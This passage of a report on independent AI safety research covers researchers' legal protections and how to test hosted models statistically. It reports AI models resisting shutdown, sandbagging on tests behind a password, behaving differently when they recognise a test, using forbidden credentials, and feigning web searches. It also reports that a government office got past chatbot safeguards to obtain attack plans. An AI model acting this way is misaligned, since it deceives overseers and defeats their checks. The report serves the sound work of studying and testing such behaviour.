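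An AI developer harmed only by bad publicity would face the same difficulty as X. But the case is an imperfect guide to AI research. It concerned public posts, while a researcher can usually obtain a hosted model's replies only under a contract with the company. A developer might also claim losses that do not depend on publication, such as the cost of repairing a disrupted service. Although CCDH has won so far, it has been defending itself for more than three years, and few independent researchers could afford such a long legal defense.

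### Visa restrictions

The US government has also acted against people who study technology companies. In May 2025, the State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. In December, it told consular officers to look for applicants who had worked on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and seek grounds for refusing them. Later that month, it barred five people from the country: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated news sites for disinformation risk; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse.

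The US government declared Imran Ahmed, an online disinformation researcher and lawful permanent resident, deportable. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reported that a court intervened a day after he sued.

The government named the five for their work on online content, not for testing AI models. But people who study harmful chatbot replies often work in trust and safety, one of the fields on the December list. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy in March 2026. It said some noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking publicly, and it suspended its in-person events in the United States.

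On July 14, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. He found in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026) that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalizing a viewpoint. The suspension applies beyond the coalition's members, but it does not stop the government from acting against a researcher on other grounds. Boasberg also declined to issue a separate order against retaliation. The Knight Institute, which helped bring the case, reports in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* that by late October he had partly granted the coalition's request to clarify his ruling and had asked for more arguments.

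### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises to good-faith researchers. One of them, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

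The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, would not restrict a study because its results might embarrass the company, and would restore wrongly suspended accounts. It would also offer an appeals process and an access program with independent reviewers. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers on the company's behalf and take responsibility for any misuse.

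In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them, and respect users' privacy. Anyone who came across other people's data would stop, report it and delete their copies. Researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Before accepting such a rule, a researcher should check whether it allows them to tell a regulator during that time.

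Even if a company accepts the whole proposal and gives up its right to sue, it cannot prevent a prosecution or make illegal images legal. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

Their survey of seven companies in early 2024 found that none offered clear protection for all good-faith safety research.

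| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users some reason for enforcement | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None found | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
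| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests, with conditions | No | No | No |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading a draft of the proposal, though the researchers still found the wording ambiguous.

### What companies offer in 2026

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. Organizations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if others sue over authorized work. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne meant the safe harbor to build on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

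This closely resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The announcement did not include measures from the technical half, such as an appeals process or a promise to restore accounts. Protection also covers only systems the adopting organization owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may need promises from both the shop and the developer of the underlying model. HackerOne listed Anthropic as a customer but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the new terms.

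Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and OpenAI invites good-faith security reports through one. But a bounty can limit a researcher's freedom to warn others. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5's biology safeguards across ten questions, and it required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who test responsibly and follow the company's disclosure rules. The promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has given access, so outside researchers with ordinary accounts can't count on it.

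### Would a safe harbor protect bad actors?

Critics of safe harbors worry that a criminal caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterward. Someone who sold a jailbreak, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection. HackerOne's general security safe harbor similarly excludes research done for extortion.

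This is a good answer for the legal half, because a company can still sue once the facts are clear. It is weaker for the technical half, because a user whose suspicious account stays open may get dangerous information before anyone reviews the case, and a later ban can't undo that.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their institution, account key, sensitive topics and timetable. When an AI company's systems flag an account, staff would compare its activity with the registered plan. They could suspend an unregistered account at once. A registered researcher could appeal to an independent reviewer, who would ideally decide in about 30 days.

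Registration would make it harder to pose as a researcher, but it would favor people at recognized institutions and let the company identify which account is testing its model. The company could then treat that account differently, as Volkswagen's software did with official tests, so a careful researcher would want to compare the results with those from an ordinary account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed on the balance between wider research and misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

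### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from retaliation at work, so they do little for outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect outside researchers, or even most contractors. The law also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but people who report this way get no special protection from being sued or having their accounts closed.

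New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section. The state's general labor law protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report illegal activity or a serious danger to the public. It does not cover an academic with no working relationship to the developer.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants who learn of a breach through their work. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act. A paid evaluator would probably qualify. A university researcher might argue that they also learned of the breach through work, but the directive is meant for people who could face work-related retaliation for reporting. Someone who tests a chatbot at home and then loses their account would probably not qualify.

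### Giving trade secrets to officials

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals whether or not they are employees. It gives them immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An outside researcher who received an internal test report could rely on this immunity to show it to a state attorney general.

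The immunity applies only if the researcher suspects a violation of law, and a dangerous model may not violate any. A broken promise in a safety framework counts only if some law makes it enforceable. The immunity does not cover giving the document to a journalist or posting it online, and it does not excuse breaking into a computer to get it. It also does not mention foreign officials, so a researcher in the United States who wants to send a company's secrets to the European Commission should get legal advice first. EU trade-secret law has its own exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, whether or not they work for the company.

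## Testing a model through its public interface

A researcher with an ordinary account can test a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks and recording what it does. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a single alarming conversation is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. The researcher has to repeat the tasks and count how often the alarming behavior occurs.

Official guidance on such tests is new. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduced a draft guide written partly for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, followed in July. Both guides mainly cover automated tests of capability, but most of their advice also suits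 a simple test of behavior.

### Planning the test

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI agent for office work, and a researcher suspects that the agent ignores limits on what it may use. The researcher sets up a fake business on their own computer and asks the agent to match the month's payments to the invoices in a folder. A few of the invoices are locked, and the folder also contains an administrator's login name and password, which the instructions forbid the agent to use. A well-behaved agent would report the locked invoices and finish the rest.

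The researcher first writes down a claim that the test could refute: the agent uses the forbidden credential in at least 2% of runs. The researcher also decides in advance that the test will support the claim if the whole range of plausible rates lies above 2%, refute it if the whole range lies below 2%, and be inconclusive otherwise.

The researcher next sets the tasks and the grading rule. The rule here counts any attempt to log in with the credential, successful or not, but not opening the file that contains it. A researcher who leaves the rule open will be tempted to settle borderline cases in favor of the claim. Depositing a dated copy of the plan in a public registry, known as preregistration, lets others confirm that the researcher set the rule before seeing the results.

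*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) has a clear grading rule. The researchers set the correct level of urgency for each message beforehand and mainly measured the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated below that level. The chatbots made 23 such errors and reported high confidence in every one, so their stated confidence would have been useless for grading.

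Most tests need some trial and error to make the task clear to the model. The International Network advises using separate material for this and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the test items for the final count. It calls failure to keep the trial material and final test items apart "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. A researcher who rewords a task until the agent misbehaves, then reports the rate of misbehavior for that wording, will overstate the problem.

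### Running and grading the test

The researcher records the model's exact version, the company serving it, the date, any standing instructions and tools, and settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering. The serving company matters because the same model can be noticeably more capable on one host than on another. If a consumer app doesn't let users choose the version, the researcher should save whatever the screen shows. Replies can vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because the provider's servers also introduce variation.

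A rate is more informative when there is something to compare it with. To test whether an update made the agent less careful, the researcher runs the same tasks on the older version. If the question is whether a model helps people do something dangerous, the researcher compares people who use it with a similar group working without it.

The researcher plans 200 runs of the bookkeeping test, ten on each of 20 tasks, and starts each run in a new session so that nothing carries over. Running one task 200 times would give a precise rate for that task but little information about any other. A few trial runs first will reveal any broken tools.

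Graders should not know which model produced a transcript. Grading is easy in the bookkeeping test because the fake business's server records every login attempt. Judging whether medical advice is safe is harder, and many researchers use another model to do it. The International Network recommends checking such a grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

Finally, the researcher keeps complete logs of every input, reply and action, including runs that broke down and the reason for excluding them.

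### Harmless stand-in tasks

The fake business lets the researcher study misuse of a credential without exposing anyone's real accounts. Similar substitutes let researchers study hazardous fields without producing hazardous material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a study of whether AI helps people develop weapons could violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Its results could also be an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. Researchers therefore often test similar but harmless procedures, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. For hacking, they can use a practice server they own.

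Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, applied this approach in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks such as growing human cells and producing a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent marker. Staff mixed samples from the two groups so that assessors could not tell which group had produced each one.

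Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

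An outside researcher could copy most of this design, but the models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. A test through ordinary accounts measures the product with its safeguards on. A researcher who uses a stand-in task also has to argue that the skills carry over to the real one. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a beginner could carry out a whole project.

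### What nine failures in 200 runs show

Suppose the bookkeeping agent uses the forbidden credential in 9 of 200 runs, or 4.5%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number, so the researcher should report a range. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low rates. For k failures in n runs, let p = k/n and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is then:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

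For the bookkeeping test this is (0.045 + 0.0096 ± 0.0303) / 1.0192, or about 2.4% to 8.3%. If many researchers repeated the test and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The whole interval is above 2%, so the result supports the claim.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.6% to 7.4%, which would have made the result inconclusive. Its worst fault is that the interval has zero width when a test finds no failures. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this wrongly implies certainty.

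The comparison with the older agent also has to account for chance. If the older version used the credential in 1 of 200 runs, the update probably made the agent worse, because two agents equally likely to use the credential would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. If the older version used it in 4 of 200 runs, chance alone would produce the gap about one time in four, and the researcher could not attribute the gap to the update.

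A commercial model can realistically fail a few percent of safety tests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reported that three large models, tested through their companies' APIs, gave unsafe answers 2.5% to 4.3% of the time on one standard set of safety tests and 3.4% to 5.5% on another. These rates do not apply directly to everyday use, where most requests are harmless.

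The interval allows only for chance, not for a bad grading rule or for tasks that differ from real work. If the failures cluster in a few tasks, it will also be too narrow as an estimate for bookkeeping in general. Using results from 22 models, NIST has demonstrated a statistical method that estimates and accounts for the difficulty of each question. A researcher without a statistician can at least publish the number of failures on each task.

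If real bookkeeping jobs resembled the test, a million of them would lead to about 45,000 uses of a forbidden credential, with a plausible range of 24,000 to 83,000.

### Rare failures

If a model fails on 1% of tasks, the chance that it completes 300 without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A researcher who runs 300 tasks and sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

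By a shortcut called the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n runs, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 runs. The Wilson formula is slightly more cautious and puts the limit for 300 runs at 1.3%. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) used the Wilson formula to calculate limits of about 3.6% after 100 runs without a failure and 0.038% after 10,000.

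The same arithmetic gives the number of runs a researcher needs for a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure at least once.

| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |

A researcher who stopped at 300 runs would miss a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs about three times in four. Whether that matters depends on the harm, because a thousand break-ins would be a disaster, while a thousand badly formatted spreadsheets would only be a nuisance.

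Cost limits what outsiders can find this way. At 50 cents a run, 3,000 runs cost $1,500 and 30,000 cost $15,000. The caps on requests that Charnock and colleagues describe may prevent the larger test at any price. Several groups could share the work by running the same published test on the same version of the model and pooling their counts.

### ChatGPT Health

The best-documented recent test of this kind concerned ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the service told people with urgent symptoms to get help quickly enough. They used the public website from January 9 to 11 and began a new conversation for every question.

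Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each one was before agreeing on an answer. The team ran each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark playing down the symptoms. The team specified eight hypotheses about these factors in advance. Only the hypothesis that the remark changed the advice in borderline cases held up after they corrected for the number of tests.

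The most alarming result was that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). It told these patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the physicians would have sent them to an emergency department. All 64 responses were based on just two medical scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors and a dangerous complication of diabetes for the other five. The service made no such errors in 128 responses to four other emergencies that were more obvious, including stroke and bacterial meningitis. The test found a repeatable failure on the asthma case, but two scenarios are too few to estimate the error rate for emergencies in general.

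The team also found that the service's crisis message for suicidal users appeared unreliably. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 runs when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included laboratory results and vital signs. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a developer could investigate it directly.

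OpenAI disputed the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." The company told Medical Economics that it had built the service for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people could use it so far, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

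Outsiders could examine this objection because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released their cases. The original prompt had told the service to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six other models. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. With the original prompt, the six models underestimated the emergencies in 8 of 48 responses, and all eight errors came from one version of the asthma case. When the models answered the same four emergency cases in their own words, they underestimated the emergencies in 50% of responses. But all of those errors were advice to get care the same day, which the graders had to fit into one of the four categories.

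This replication supports part of OpenAI's criticism, because the format clearly affects the measured rate. It does not refute the asthma failure, and it cannot show how ChatGPT Health would have done with a different prompt. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, leaned toward caution in a triage test. Structured tests therefore do not make every product look dangerous.

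### Child safety and attack planning

*CAREBench* (2026) tested seven models on child safety through their APIs, running every prompt three times. Its automated grader judged 2.3% of responses from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unacceptable, compared with 58.0% from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Testing several models on identical prompts is useful because one developer's low rate shows that much safer responses are possible. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

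The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four major chatbots. It got past their safeguards and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the chatbots had refused at first and that the findings led to new calls for congressional oversight. The results show that the safeguards can fail, but not whether the plans would work or whether they offered anything a search engine doesn't.

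### Why finding a danger proves more than not finding one

A repeatable success proves that a capability or failure exists, at least for that version of the model under those conditions, even if critics think the test is unrealistic. But models sometimes find the answer online or exploit a flaw in the test, so someone should read the transcripts of successful runs before announcing the results.

A negative result has many more possible explanations than a positive one. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misunderstood the task, needed better tools or recognized the test. The failure may also be too rare to appear in the number of runs performed, or may occur only in situations the researcher did not think to try.

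Tests of whether models let people shut them down show how a negative result can mislead. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Despite instructions to allow this, OpenAI's Codex-mini resisted in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Every model from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied. But Palisade's later *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 runs with thirteen models, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also sometimes subverted a shutdown. The larger sample may explain the different result, but xAI's model was also newer, and the behavior depended on how the researchers worded the instruction.

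Negative results are still worth publishing if the researcher states their limits. For example, if an agent makes no forbidden logins in 3,000 runs of 20 tasks, the researcher can report a rate below about 0.1% on those tasks, but can't conclude that the agent is safe. Such a result may stop a regulator from pursuing a false alarm.

The asymmetry can also tempt researchers to keep trying until something goes wrong. Someone who sends a model 10,000 requests may well find one terrible reply. That reply is real, but researchers need the other 9,999 to tell whether it points to a common danger or a very rare one.

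## How public tests mislead, and how to check

A researcher can count a model's failures correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model is safer or more dangerous than it is. An outside researcher can check for most of these errors with an ordinary account, though some of the checks are weak.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a hard task only because the tester stopped it too early. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may use in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured the effect of raising that limit. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5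 million tokens added 11.9 points. On a medical test, a similar increase made almost no difference.

Some of the gain on the exam came from telling the model whether each answer was right and letting it try again. Without that feedback, the gain was 8.3 points. A hacker often gets the same kind of feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked.

In 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this well-funded team did not find the models' maximum ability. Newer models also tended to benefit more from large limits, so a test with a small fixed limit can miss much of the progress from one model to the next.

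Researchers can check this by running the same tasks at several limits, each perhaps three times the last, and plotting the success rate. If the rate is still rising at the largest limit they can afford, they should report the rate at that limit as a minimum.

### Safeguards that mask a capability

A tester who counts every refusal as a failure to do the task will underestimate what the model can do. The usual sign of this mistake is that the model handles harmless problems well but gives vague or unfinished replies to hazardous ones of similar difficulty.

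An outside researcher can count refusals separately from failed attempts and pair each hazardous task with a harmless one that needs the same skill. For example, a model may refuse to attack a flawed practice server but find and fix the flaw when asked to review the server's code. That shows the model can recognize the flaw, though not that it could exploit it.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this. It could also happen by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only hides it.

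*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 working hours to identify those two, and could study transcripts, try different prompts and examine some of the models' internal values. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, but missed the other and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

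The first team deliberately made the sandbagging models hard to identify by training them to imitate a weaker model and giving the normal models odd habits that looked suspicious. A model that reasoned openly about underperforming might be easier to catch. But the result is still a strong reason not to accuse a model of sandbagging based on its replies alone.

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing will get about 50 of 200 four-choice questions right by guessing. A score of 35 or less would happen by luck less than one time in a hundred, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small models instructed to underperform, or "sandbag". The models tended to favor certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers, which can leave the score close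 to chance. A score well below chance therefore suggests sandbagging, but a higher score does not rule it out.

Retraining works better. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Some companies let customers retrain hosted models through an API, so outsiders can occasionally try this. But the training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement does not prove a model was sandbagging.

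### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it treats the scenario as a simulation without real consequences.

Current models are very good at recognizing tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether each record of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

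*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 models with published weights and found that measures of awareness were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. Awareness does sometimes affect behavior, though. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its remarks about being tested. The model then became more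 likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios that tempted it to do so.

Outsiders can look in a model's replies for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

A better check is to measure how easily the model can recognize the test. Li and colleagues' software is public and needs only API access. It mixes records of the test with records of real conversations and asks the model to tell them apart. The real conversations should come from the same model or a close relative, because differences in writing style can distort the score. If the test is easy to recognize, the researcher can remove the clues that reveal it and run it again. A large change in the failure rate would suggest that the first result depended on those clues.

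The researcher can also add a sentence saying the task is not a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model trained to produce a marker in tests, and the marker almost disappeared. An ordinary model may not believe the sentence, so an unchanged result is not reassuring.

Some tests can't be made realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

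### Models the public cannot test

A developer's strongest model may not be publicly available. The hacking tests by McFadyen and colleagues included a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had provided to the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Researchers limited to public models could not have tested it.

Public tests cannot measure a company's unreleased models. A researcher can run the same tasks on the company's successive releases and report the trend, but should say that the results cover only the versions tested. If a public model has a dangerous ability, the company's stronger unreleased models probably have it too, but the absence of that ability in the public model is almost no evidence that the stronger ones lack it.

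### Missing comparison groups: the case of biology

In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT asked students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses and outlined how to obtain them. Critics objected that no comparison group had tried the same exercise with only a search engine. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND included such a group and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' attack plans.

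More recent comparisons have had mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core tasks.

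Laboratory work requires skills that computer tasks don't test. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials.

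The trial does not settle the question for later models. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Better models can stop giving wrong sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that some specialized biology systems already give fewer of them. Users may also get better at using the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. The researchers caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. But a newer model's higher test scores would not show that it helps novices in the laboratory, and finding out would take another trial.

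An outside researcher can run a small comparison on a harmless task. With 20 people in each group, it would probably detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 60% but would usually miss a rise to 30%. A researcher who can't recruit anyone should at least check how much of the chatbot's answer an ordinary search would find.

### Answers that sound expert but do not work

Models write wrong instructions as fluently as correct ones. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI requested their first laboratory materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A tester who judged the advice by its confidence and detail would have overestimated its value.

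When it is safe, the best way to check a model's answer is to try it, for example by running the code on a practice server or following the instructions for a harmless substitute. Otherwise, an expert has to grade the written answers, and the researcher can mix in some with deliberate errors. If the expert misses those errors, their approval of the model's answers is weak evidence that the answers are correct.

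### Contrived scenarios

Researchers often design a scenario to provoke the behavior they are looking for. They might give an agent an urgent goal, block the permitted way to reach it, and leave a password in view. A failure there is real, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in ordinary work. Researchers should remove the pressures one at a time and publish the failure rate for every version, including the mildest.

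Outsiders can also test chatbots on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and removed the last reply from each. They had three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models write new replies, counted several kinds of misbehavior, and compared the rates with those in actual ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were too high or too low by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. An outsider who found a failure in 1 of every 1,000 replies this way could therefore guess that the true rate was somewhere between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 400.

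Individual estimates can be much worse. Even with its private data, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI compared the WildChat estimates only with its own chat service, so the method may not work for other companies' models or for agents.

### Faulty automatic graders

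An automatic grader's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose the grader flags a share f of all replies. The researcher checks a sample by hand and finds that the grader catches a share c of the real failures and wrongly flags a share b of the acceptable replies. The true failure rate is then about:

(f − b) / (c − b)

If the grader flags 3% of replies, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies, the true failure rate is about 1.1%, and roughly two-thirds of flagged replies are false alarms. The hand-checked sample must include replies that the grader passed, or the researcher will not know how many failures the grader missed.

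Another difficulty for outsiders is that companies usually hide a model's raw reasoning. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their grader, the average error of the WildChat estimates for deception and similar misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Models that change without notice

A company can change a model without changing its name, so a danger can appear or disappear between two tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher testing the model then could have mistaken a temporary fault for a property of the model.

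Some APIs report how likely the model considered each possible next token, expressed as a logarithm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these numbers to detect changes. They repeatedly sent the letter "x" and averaged the number for each of m tokens, once for an earlier period and once for a later one. The difference between the periods is:

S = (1/m) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

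The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers shuffled all the readings into two random groups many times and recalculated S each time. If very few shuffles give an S as large as the original, the service has probably changed. Checking a model every hour this way would cost about 14 cents a year.

Researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with published weights, which other companies often host, and none involved OpenAI's 19 services. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

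Only about a quarter of the surveyed services reported these numbers. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a method that needs only the model's ordinary replies. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so the model's choice varies between them even with its randomness setting at the minimum. A tiny change to the model changes how often it picks each one. For a model with published weights, a researcher can instead compare the service's replies with those of a private copy, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes.

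These methods show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters for safety. A researcher should run one of them throughout a long test and repeat a few of the original tasks at the end. If the service changed partway through, the researcher should analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

### Is black-box access enough?

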